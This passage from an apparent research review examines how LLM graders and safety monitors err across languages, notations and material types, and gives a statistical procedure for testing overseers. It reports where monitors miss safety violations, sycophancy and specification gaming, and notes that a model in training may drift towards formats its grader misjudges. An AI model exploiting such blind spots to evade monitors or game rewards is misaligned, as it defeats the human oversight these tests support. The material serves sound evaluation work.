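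Feldhus and colleagues conclude that comparing graders across verdict forms partly measures the output stage and can understate how well a model judges. They suggest reading the judgement from the model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. In one attention head of Gemma-3-12B, they found a single direction of activity that tracked the judgement. Pushing the activity along that direction raised the rating of the lake sentences from three to four. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial graders don't have. The experiments covered only short verdicts from models with at most 27 billion parameters. A larger grader that reasons before it answers may turn its judgement into a verdict differently.

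## Graders and monitors across human languages and kinds of material

A correct answer is still correct in translation, so a grader should give both versions the same verdict. Human language is the best-measured difference in format in practical oversight, partly because developers already use graders in languages for which they have few human raters.

### The same answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models translated versions of the same items from five datasets. Together the datasets covered 25 languages, though no single dataset included them all. The models received instructions in English and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from one to five.

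Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a rater. Researchers normally use kappa to measure agreement among several people rating the same items. It has the same form as Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that match, and the expected agreement is the share that would match if each verdict came at random from the overall mix of verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

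The average kappa was about 0.3 according to Fu and Liu's summary, but the individual results they print average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Two languages got the same verdict more often than these values might suggest. The last column of the table shows how often, calculated from the other two figures in the table.

| Grader | Material | Correct answers accepted (%) | Kappa | Matching verdicts (%) |
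|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 85.0 | 0.24 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Mathematics | 56.3 | 0.19 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Translations | 53.6 | 0.15 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Questions about a passage | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in the table but also the most matching verdicts. It accepted nearly everything, so random verdicts with the same acceptance rate would match 95% of the time, leaving little room to beat chance. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, warn that kappa falls towards zero on answers like these even when raw agreement is high. Other results in the table do show serious inconsistency. When Aya graded the same correct mathematics answer in two languages, its verdicts matched 60% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

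Every answer in the study was the dataset's own reference answer, so an ideal grader would have accepted them all. Aya rejected 44% of the mathematics answers, and Llama rejected 46% of the translations. A few of these rejections may be due to poor references, but most are probably false rejections. The study included no wrong answers, so it can't show whether graders accept more of them in some languages than in others.

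Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English ones best. On questions about a passage, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Agreement with English was lower for languages such as Arabic and Telugu. Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training does not directly improve consistency, because Aya, which was trained for many languages, did no better than the other models. Its average kappa for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.27, the same as Qwen2.5-72B, a model more than twice its size. This comparison is weak evidence, since the models differ in many other ways.

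### Does a good prompt work in every language?

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by comparing nine prompting strategies, such as adding worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the grader to act as a professional translator, or translating the instructions into the language of the answer. Four open models used these strategies in 27 languages and produced about 1.07 million scores from one to five. Most of the answers were again human-written references.

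The researchers compared how each pair of graders ranked the strategies by score. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the strategies in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The columns group languages by how much text and data are available in them.

| Task | High: 4 languages | Middle: 3 | Lower middle: 2 | Low: 18 |
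|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Summaries | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Answering questions | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

For translation, agreement fell from 0.46 in languages such as English and French to 0.04 in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, though not steadily. The other two tasks showed almost no agreement to begin with. These figures measure how closely graders agree on the ranking of strategies, not how accurately they score. Two graders could produce the same ranking and both misjudge the translations, or produce different rankings while both scoring the translations accurately, especially where nearly every score is close to five and tiny differences decide the order.

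A strategy that helped one grader could harm another. Compared with plain English instructions, translated instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's score fell by 2.16 points. Part of Gemma's rise came from its unusually low scores with the plain instructions. Faulty translations may explain part of Aya's fall, since native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages.

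The best evidence on accuracy comes from comparing model and human scores for translations into African languages. When Gemma and Aya graded with English instructions that named the language and said not to penalise it, their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 and 0.33 respectively. Translating the instructions raised Gemma's correlation to 0.46 but lowered Aya's to 0.22, so testing this change on one model doesn't show whether it will help another.

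Average scores also varied more between low-resource languages, meaning those with little available text. For translation, the gap between the highest and lowest language averages was 0.13 points in the high-resource group and 1.60 in the low-resource group. That comparison exaggerates the graders' inconsistency, because the low-resource group has many more languages and includes machine translations that really differ in quality. For summaries, which people wrote, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.51.

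Mehrabi and colleagues write that a model's ability to generate text in a language does not predict how reliably it will evaluate text in that language. They state this as a premise in their introduction and didn't test it by measuring how well their graders write. It is plausible, since a model may write fluent Swahili and still miss an error in a Swahili proof, while another may understand Yoruba that it could not write well. It is therefore safest for developers to test a grader's verdicts in each language rather than treat fluent writing as evidence that the verdicts are right.

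### Agreement with human raters

Researchers often don't test graders in the languages where a test would be most informative. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the grader with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for conversations in five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and in three of those the grader was used on answers in low-resource languages.

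The few direct comparisons suggest that how well graders agree with people depends on the language. In one reviewed study, agreement was lower when graders scored single answers instead of choosing between two, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Another study tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give higher scores when people disagreed about an answer, most strongly in lower-resource languages and languages with non-Latin scripts. Graders may therefore be too lenient in these languages as well as too strict, and Fu and Liu's test could detect only strictness.

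The review also covers a narrow range of languages. No paper in it included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

### Using disagreement to improve a grader

If a grader accepts an answer in Italian and rejects the same answer in Thai, one of its verdicts must be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) use such conflicts to decide when a grader should judge again. The grader translates an item into several randomly chosen languages, judges each version separately and gives a reason each time. It then calculates the share of version pairs whose verdicts match. If the share is below 0.8, the grader judges again after seeing all the earlier verdicts and reasons, for up to three rounds. With four versions, a single differing verdict lowers the share to 0.5, so the process stops early only when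 the verdicts are unanimous.

Unlike Fu and Liu's test, this one had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a grader that accepted every answer would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks, one about causes and effects and one about the endings of short stories.

| Grader | Causes, single verdict (%) | Causes, new method (%) | Stories, single verdict (%) | Stories, new method (%) |
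|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 60.6 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 95.2 |

The gain on stories removed more than two fifths of GPT-4.1's errors. Some of the benefit comes from judging twice. When Qwen reconsidered its verdicts in the original language alone, its accuracy rose to 60.7% on causes and 75.6% on stories, but it rose more with several languages.

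A majority vote across languages worked much less well. On causes, it lowered Qwen's accuracy to 49.0%, no better than guessing. As with panels of different models, a vote can't correct errors that most of the voters share. The written reasons seem to matter more, because the grader can weigh them. Qwen changed 5.7% of its verdicts after the first round when few or no languages dissented, compared with about 18% when the languages were more divided. In both groups, most changes corrected an error.

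Fu and Lu also report that the method raised kappa, but their kappa figures don't fit the accuracies. If GPT-4.1 judged the same balanced set of story items in every language and was right 94.6% of the time on average, its kappa would be at least 0.78. They report 0.29, so they must have calculated kappa on different items or in a way they don't describe. The accuracies are more useful anyway, since a grader can be consistently wrong. In their longer runs, verdicts kept getting more consistent after the third round while accuracy fell.

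### Exam answers, essays and plots

Graders must also handle different kinds of material. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers. The table shows how closely the models' rankings of the work matched the human ranking, as a range from the worst model to the best. Only three of the models could read plots.

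| Material | Number marked | Help for the grader | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | 771 | None | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook answers | 1,151 | None | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers | 1,151 | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Sets of five short essays | 55 | None | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 | General scoring scale and the code notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |

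The human markers barely agreed with each other on the essays, with an average correlation of 0.05 between two markers. A model can't closely match rankings this unstable, so its low correlation with the markers is little evidence of whether it can judge an essay.

The essay results also show that average error, a common measure of accuracy, can mislead. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models marking guidance and example essays with their marks, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, well below the 6.8 points by which two people typically differed. The rank correlation was still only 0.03. The models had apparently learned what marks people usually give, but not how to tell which essays deserved higher ones.

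On school and textbook questions, giving the models a correct solution helped them catch wrong answers but didn't stop them from failing correct ones. Without the solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, often because the answer looked plausible but had the wrong value. With it, this happened only twice. But the number of answers that all five models failed and people had given full marks rose from 9 to 12. These answers were often rounded or worded differently from the reference. In one case, the reference was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected the more exact 9.361. Rule-based answer checkers have the same weakness, though here it affected few of the 1,151 answers.

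Yeadon and colleagues' results are good evidence that success on one kind of work does not carry over to another, but they do not isolate the effect of format, because the content changed along with it. An essay differs from an exam answer in its subject, its length and whether it has a single right answer. The writers also differed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the exam, school and textbook answers, while the essays and plots included students' work.

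### Monitors on code, questions and reasoning

The same limitation applies to most of the evidence on monitors. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 3,010 samples. Half contain misbehaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart written for essentially the same task. The samples fall into three categories:

- safety violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request;
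- sycophancy and bias, in which a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading hint;
- specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the task intends.

The table shows, in per cent, how often four monitors missed misbehaviour and how often they raised false alarms when they gave only a true-or-false verdict.

| Monitor | Safety: missed | Safety: false alarms | Sycophancy: missed | Sycophancy: false alarms | Gaming: missed | Gaming: false alarms |
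|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 18 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 10 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 40 | 24 | 18 | 21 | 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 52 | 49 | 14 | 38 | 47 |

No monitor was reliable in every category. DeepSeek-V3 missed almost no safety violations, but it missed a third of the sycophantic answers and flagged 65% of the harmless samples in the gaming category. Across all 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

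Some of the false alarms on safety may come from wrong labels. For general questions in that category, Yang and colleagues labeled a response harmless if people had preferred it to another, but the better of two responses can still be harmful. Stronger monitors may also do better, since most of those tested were inexpensive models.

The categories contain different kinds of material, so differences between them do not isolate the effect of code or prose. For example, the safety samples have no separate reasoning tasks, and the sycophancy samples have no code. Comparing code with written answers within the gaming category is somewhat better. On code, Qwen3-8B flagged 57% of the bad samples and 47% of the harmless ones, a gap of 10 points. On written answers, it flagged 63% and 13%, a gap of 50 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B had gaps of 16 points on code and 56 on written answers. Code is a common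 format for these models, so rarity is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks also differed, since the code came from programming exercises and the written answers from areas such as workplace judgement and factual questions.

Training on one kind of material did not reliably help with another. After Qwen3-4B was trained on safety violations in code, its miss rate for such violations in new code samples fell from 59% to almost zero, and its false alarm rate fell from 29% to 3%. On written answers, its miss rate for safety violations rose from 17% to 27% while its false alarm rate fell from 51% to 39%, so it was hardly better at telling violations from acceptable answers. Its miss rate for gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A monitor's success on familiar violations in code may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on anything else.

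In one AutoMonitor-Bench comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the samples the same but changed the form of the verdict by asking monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found.

| Monitor | Missed: verdict only (%) | Missed: with evidence (%) | False alarms: verdict only (%) | False alarms: with evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 13 | 41 | 53 |
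| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 7 | 36 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 20 | 39 | 36 |

All four monitors missed fewer bad samples when they had to quote evidence. For three of them, false alarms rose by more than misses fell, so they became worse overall at separating bad samples from harmless ones. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. The prompt that asked for evidence also had longer, more detailed instructions, so the form of the verdict may not be the only cause.

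None of the studies described here, including the one by Yang and colleagues, gave monitors the same transcript in two languages or two notations. They also don't report accuracy by language for content classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. The review of multilingual graders includes four papers on safety or toxicity, and three of them did not check the grader against any human or reference labels.

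Monitors probably also do worse in some languages, given the results for graders, but we can't infer from those results how much worse or which errors would increase. A monitor that only partly understands a transcript could miss a harmful action or flag harmless text that it can't follow. Measuring these effects would require matched pairs of transcripts that differ only in language or notation.

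## How to test an overseer for format-dependent errors

A direct way to test for format-dependent errors is to give an overseer the same items in several formats and compare its verdicts on each item. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the formats the overseer will meet in use, such as languages, notations and layouts, and decide which of them it must handle.
2. Collect items with known correct verdicts, including both right and wrong answers or, for a monitor, both harmful and harmless actions.
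3. Rewrite each item in the other formats by a method that guarantees the same meaning.
4. In every format, add versions whose meaning has changed enough to change the correct verdict.
5. Run the overseer on all the versions and compare its verdicts item by item.

The list of formats for testing a monitor should also include formats that the monitored system could switch to. The wrong answers should come from real models, including strong ones, because Zhou and colleagues found that graders miss far more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's. The fourth step is needed because a grader that accepts everything would pass any test that used only changes that preserve meaning.

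### A model audit: four answer checkers

Xin applied this method to four ordinary answer checkers. The audit used 43 transformations on 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems and produced 307,420 verdicts. Many transformations, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, preserve an answer's value by construction, so every rejection is a false rejection. Others change the value, so every acceptance is a false acceptance.

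Two of the four checkers are settings of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. The table shows how they treated rewrites with the same value.

| Checker | Rewrites counted | Accepted (%) | Gave any verdict (%) | Accepted when it gave a verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Three-stage checker (text, number, algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 100 |
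| Math-Verify, default setting | 31,266 | 79.9 | 100 | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8 | 100 | 53.8 |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so naming the library is not enough to identify the checker.

Xin describes the inputs as identical, but the number of rewrites differs between checkers because the audit counts only the notations each one is designed to handle. For example, the text comparison is not designed to handle sets, so its score leaves out the 634 rewritten sets, all of which it rejected. This is a fair way to judge whether a program works as designed, but a developer whose models write sets needs the full count, which would put the range at about 42% to 87% instead of 53.8% to 95.2%.

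The audit also counts rejections separately from cases where a checker returns no verdict because it crashed or ran out of time. The three-stage checker never rejected an equivalent answer, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. It needs a better parser for those notations, whereas the Math-Verify settings need better rules for comparing answers. Counting a crash as a rejection would hide this difference and make a checker that crashes on wrong answers look good at rejecting them.

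The three-stage checker did accept some wrong answers. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the checker rejected all 1,081 wrong answers whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates differences of up to one part in ten thousand. Its overall false acceptance rate on these answers was 16.0%, but that figure depends mostly on how many large numbers were in the test. Reporting errors separately for each kind of item shows which wrong answers the checker accepts.

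### What changes when the overseer is a model

A model may give different verdicts on the same item, which a rule-based checker normally does not. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that first runs a grader several times on each unchanged item to measure how often its verdict varies. The tool then tests the grader on rewrites that should not change the verdict and on edits that should lower it. The table shows results for two graders, with the rewrites and edits written by the model Kimi K3.

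| Task | Grader | Verdict changed on repeat (%) | Verdict changed after rewriting (%) | Worsened answers marked down (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring conversations from 1 to 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0 | 12.2 | 68.9 |
| Scoring conversations from 1 to 10 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 2.4 | 53.0 |
| Choosing the better of two search answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.6 | 8.1 | Not tested |
| Choosing the better of two search answers | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 13.8 | Not tested |
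| Checking school mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67.6 |
| Checking school mathematics | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

On the search answers, Gemma almost never changed its verdict when it graded the same item twice, but it changed 13.8% of its verdicts when the items were rewritten. Repeating a test is therefore a poor way to measure sensitivity to format. On conversations, Gemma was more consistent than the other grader but detected only about half of the worsened answers, and in mathematics it detected fewer than one in ten.

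Some of the missed edits may have been too mild. When Qwen3.8-Max wrote the edits instead of Kimi K3, DeepSeek marked down only 48.6% of the worsened mathematics answers. Across all the graders, changing the model that wrote the edits shifted detection rates by 7.5 points on average, but shifted the results for meaning-preserving rewrites by only 0.5. A tester should therefore confirm that each edit makes the answer wrong.

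The edits should also be equally strong in every format, or a difference in detection could come from the edits rather than the format. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple programs, such as ones that corrupt numbers or drop or repeat sentences, that work unmodified in all the languages it tests. Corrupting numbers is probably the easiest of these edits to match across languages. Removing names by looking for capital letters would be less reliable, because many scripts have no capitals.

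Whether a change should affect the verdict depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. Messy layout is irrelevant to whether a summary is accurate but may matter to whether it is professional. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, built a system that designs tests for a particular grader and checks each test in three ways:

- whether the planned change and its expected effect suit the quality being graded;
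- whether the new text actually makes that change;
- whether the expected effect applies to that particular text.

Of the 133 groups of tests the system designed, 108 passed the first check and 77 (57.9%) passed all three. An older tool with a fixed list of changes had a similar rate, 21 of 35 (60%). A tester who skipped these checks would therefore blame graders for many faults in the tests.

The best protection against accidentally changing the meaning is a rewrite that is equivalent by construction. A program can replace digits with those of another script, convert units, or rename a variable throughout the code. For reasoning problems, the rules of formal logic guarantee equivalence. For example, "not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B". *LGMT* (2026) uses 20 types of change based on such rules.

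Paraphrases and translations have no such guarantee. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on three older models, checked 967 apparent failures by hand, and found that only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that outputs can also differ and both be acceptable. This is less of a problem when the verdict is pass or fail.

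Ludwick and Hsiao used GPT-5.2 to check their tests, and Hassell and colleagues also used a model to check changes that no simple rule could verify. Such a model is least dependable on rare formats, where the test matters most, because it may be as unable to read them as the overseer is. People who know the format should check a sample, as two medallists did for the respelled linguistics puzzles.

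Tests of monitors need even more human review, because a change to one message in a transcript has to fit everything that follows. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had a model alter 16 agent transcripts so that they broke a grading rule, and reviewers had to correct 14. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 11 of the 16 correctly, but with so few transcripts, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%. In two of the three benchmarks where the study tested layout changes, graders' average scores were lowest when only blank lines, spaces or indentation changed. However, each of those tests had only ten items, so a single verdict moved a score by ten points.

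Models can also fail to return a usable verdict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and a program could not read the verdicts on 30 of them. With a pass mark of five, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate on the other 180 answers, but only 79.5% accurate when the unreadable replies were counted as errors. The unreadable replies were concentrated in certain questions, and two of the 15 questions had no readable verdicts. If a rare format produces more unreadable replies, leaving them out will understate the model's errors on that format.

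### Finding where the failure happens

A drop in accuracy in the unfamiliar format doesn't identify its own cause, but four additional measurements can narrow it down. None of the grader audits described above includes all four, so this part of the procedure combines methods from research on models as solvers with the theory of graders.

A **comprehension check** is an easy question about the item that the tester asks before requesting a verdict. The tester could ask which number an answer in Khmer digits shows, or which file the agent deleted according to a transcript in Swahili. The correct reply should differ from the one the overseer would give if it assumed the item was in the default format. Otherwise, a model can answer correctly without understanding the format, as it can on half of the questions in Wu and colleagues' check for base 9.

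**Grading after translation.** The overseer translates the item into the default format and then grades its own translation. The tester already has the original, so they can check the translation separately from the verdict. If the translation is right and the verdict is now right too, the overseer had the knowledge it needed but did not use it when grading directly. If the translation is wrong, the failure began with reading the item.

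Unfamiliar notation often takes more tokens, and rewriting an item may change the verdict even when the new wording is common. To control for both effects, the tester also paraphrases the item in the familiar format, at about the same length as the unfamiliar version. If accuracy falls equally for both rewrites, the unfamiliar notation probably didn't cause the drop.

Mehta used a simpler control for length, adding spaces until all prompts for a task had the same number of characters. Token counts still differed by about 4% in a typical set of prompts because tokenizers divide spaces in different ways. The average gap between the best and worst layouts was 39.1 points overall and 39.4 points among prompts whose token counts differed by at most 5%, so length explained almost none of the gap. However, adding spaces also changes the layout, so a paraphrase is the cleaner control for an overseer.

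The tester asks the overseer to solve the same problems in each format, without seeing anyone else's answer. Its accuracy in each format estimates $c$ in the solver model and therefore gives a rough ceiling on its AUC. The tester should count unfinished attempts as failures, since models often run out of tokens on the problems they can't solve. The tester can also record how often the overseer's wrong answer matches the one under review, which estimates the shared error rate.

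| Pattern in the unfamiliar format | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The overseer fails the comprehension check | It cannot read the format |
| It passes the check, and translating first restores its accuracy | It can read the format but doesn't work well in it |
| An equally long familiar paraphrase causes the same drop | Length or rewriting, not unfamiliar notation |
| It passes the check but cannot solve the problems | It lacks the skill to work in that format |
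| It solves the problems but still misjudges answers | The comparison, the influence of the answer, or the form of the verdict |

These causes are likely, not certain, and several can occur together. The test itself can also be at fault. An early version of the experiment in *Competence, Not Accuracy* showed the grader only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, without the text of the option, so its scores carried no information about correctness, whatever the grader's ability. Reading a few complete prompts before the main run would catch this mistake.

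### A worked case with 400 items

Suppose a grader judges 400 items, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar format. These invented results show how to analyse the verdicts.

| | Right in unfamiliar format | Wrong in unfamiliar format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in familiar format | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Wrong in familiar format | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 315 | 85 | 400 |

The grader's accuracy is 360/400, or 90%, in the familiar format and 315/400, or 78.75%, in the unfamiliar one. The gap of 11.25 points depends only on the items where the result changed. If $b$ is the number right only in the familiar format, $c$ the number right only in the unfamiliar one (not the grader's competence here), and $n$ the number of items, then

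$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{60-15}{400} = 0.1125.$$

Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of items to another, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{75 - 5.06}}{400} \approx 0.021.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either side of the estimate, so the plausible range is roughly 7 to 15 points. Treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated would widen the interval to about 5 points either side. Some items are hard in any format, and comparing each item with itself removes that source of variation, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons.

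McNemar's test asks whether the changes could plausibly be a matter of luck. If format made no difference to accuracy, the 75 changed results should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{45^2}{75} = 27.$$

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 27 or more about twice in ten million. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour either this simple version of the test or one called mid-p over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious.

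The overall gap doesn't show which kind of error increased. Suppose 200 of the items contain correct answers and 200 contain wrong ones. The grader judges 50 of the correct answers accurately only in the familiar format and 2 only in the unfamiliar format. For the wrong answers, the numbers are 10 and 13. Switching to the unfamiliar format therefore raises the false rejection rate by 24 points and lowers the false acceptance rate by 1.5, so the grader would discard much more good work but would not let more bad work through. The reverse pattern could produce the same 11.25-point gap and would be much worse in a safety monitor.

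Individual results can change between formats even when the accuracy gap is zero. If the grader got 40 items right only in the familiar format and another 40 right only in the unfamiliar one, accuracy would be equal and McNemar's statistic would be zero, although one result in five had changed. Some of those changes might be random, so the tester should compare their number with the number of changes when the grader sees the familiar version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its whole method in a similar way, by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false positive.

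A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two formats are equivalent. The same paper sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and a developer testing an overseer can do the same. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a gap of 2 percentage points or more. If results changed on 18.75% of items, as in the worked case, but equally in both directions, the 95% interval would fit within that limit with about 1,800 items.

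Testing many formats also risks false alarms. If 20 formats make no real difference, a 5% threshold would still flag one of them on average. A better first step is to test whether accuracy differs among the formats at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to do this for several models that answer the same questions, and the same calculation works for one overseer with several formats.

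### Grouping versions of the same question

The calculations above assume 400 separate items. If the tester rewrote each of 100 questions in four unfamiliar ways, the 400 comparisons would not be independent, because a question that is hard to grade in one rewrite is probably hard in the others. In the extreme case, where all four rewrites of a question always give the same result, the test contains only 100 independent comparisons and the interval doubles to about 8 points either side. McNemar's statistic would also overstate the evidence.

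Miller measured this effect on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Grouping the versions of each question in the calculation made the standard error of Anthropic models' average score 1.88 times as large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made it 3.05 times as large.

A simple remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes every version of each question it draws. It then recalculates the gap, and does all this several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. This method also works for AUC and other measures that have no simple formula for the standard error.

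AUC should also be computed within groups, because comparing answers to different questions can inflate it. In a test of formats, each comparison should pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question in the same format, so each question needs several answers, some right and some wrong.

A constant penalty for a format does not change the AUC within a question and format. Suppose a grader gives right answers 9 and wrong answers 6, but takes 3 points off everything in an unfamiliar notation. Right answers in that notation score 6 and wrong ones 3, so the AUC is still 1. But with a pass mark of 7, every right answer in that notation fails. The developer could fix this with a separate pass mark for that notation, but that would not help a grader whose AUC had dropped to 0.5. A test should therefore report both the AUC and how often right answers fail and wrong answers pass at the pass mark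 in use.

### What requires known verdicts

Collecting known verdicts, often called gold labels, is usually the most expensive part of a test. Measuring only whether an overseer agrees with itself avoids that expense, and Zhu sets out which questions about a grader this measurement can answer.

| Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| How often is the grader's pass or fail correct? | Gold labels |
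| Where does it make errors, and in which direction? | Gold labels |
| Do its verdicts depend on how its instructions are worded? | Several wordings of the instructions |
| Do the items on a checklist rank answers consistently? | Neither |
| Would a pass survive a different sample of checklist items? | Neither |

The last two questions are about the checklist and the answers rather than the grader. Zhu shows this with a standard measure of whether the items on a checklist agree with each other. The measure was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels, which contain no errors. In simulations that held Haiku's error rate fixed, changing the mix of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer who used it to judge the grader's reliability would therefore mostly be measuring the checklist and the answers.

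Measured against the gold labels, Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had not made but missed only 0.1% of the points they had made. Five of the 130 checklist items with usable verdicts accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

Matched rewrites without labels can reveal conflicting verdicts, but they cannot show which verdict is wrong. They also miss errors that the grader repeats in every format. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the model's outputs were consistent but its original answer did not match the label. Some of these answers may have been acceptable, because one task allows several correct answers. To limit labelling costs, evaluators can run unlabelled rewrites on a large sample and label a smaller one that covers every format.

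The wording of a grader's instructions should be tested separately, because each deployment uses only one wording. Zhu proposes having the grader score the same answers under several wordings and measuring how much the scores vary between them. In simulations, three wordings were too few for a precise estimate. When the true variance due to wording was about 0.18, the standard deviation of estimates from single studies was about as large. Hassell and colleagues found that the order of the criteria can also affect scores. Reordering them moved 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's conversation scores by more than a point, compared with 4.0% when the grading was repeated with no changes.

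### Limits of a successful test

Passing a test shows only that an overseer can handle the formats in that test. An overseer that handles Khmer and Thai digits may still fail on Osmanya digits, and a model in training may move towards whatever notation its grader misjudges. Developers can reduce this risk by recording which formats appear in use and having a person review items in any untested format until the overseer passes a test on it.

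The test can also contain mistakes that every check misses. The ambiguous clauses in GSM-Symbolic looked irrelevant to the people who wrote them, and a translation error may be just as hard to notice. Before acting on a large gap, testers should read a random sample of the items where the verdict changed, including some where the overseer seems to have improved.

A grader's results on one set of tests may not predict its performance elsewhere. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 graders by their test results and by how well they detected unfaithful summaries that people had labelled. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 for Ludwick and Hsiao's own tests and 0.10 for tests from an older tool by Dev and colleagues. The older tool had only 55 valid cases, compared with 165 for the newer tests, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, pass rates on the older tool's general changes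 to layout and wording were a poor guide to which grader was best at detecting unfaithful summaries.

The risk grows once developers use a test to improve an overseer. Training on paraphrases made the reward model in reWordBench more consistent under other kinds of change, but when Yang and colleagues trained a monitor on safety violations in code, it did not become reliably better elsewhere. Developers should therefore keep some formats and questions out of both training and prompt design and use them only for the final test. If they change the overseer because of the result, they will need new questions and formats for the next test.
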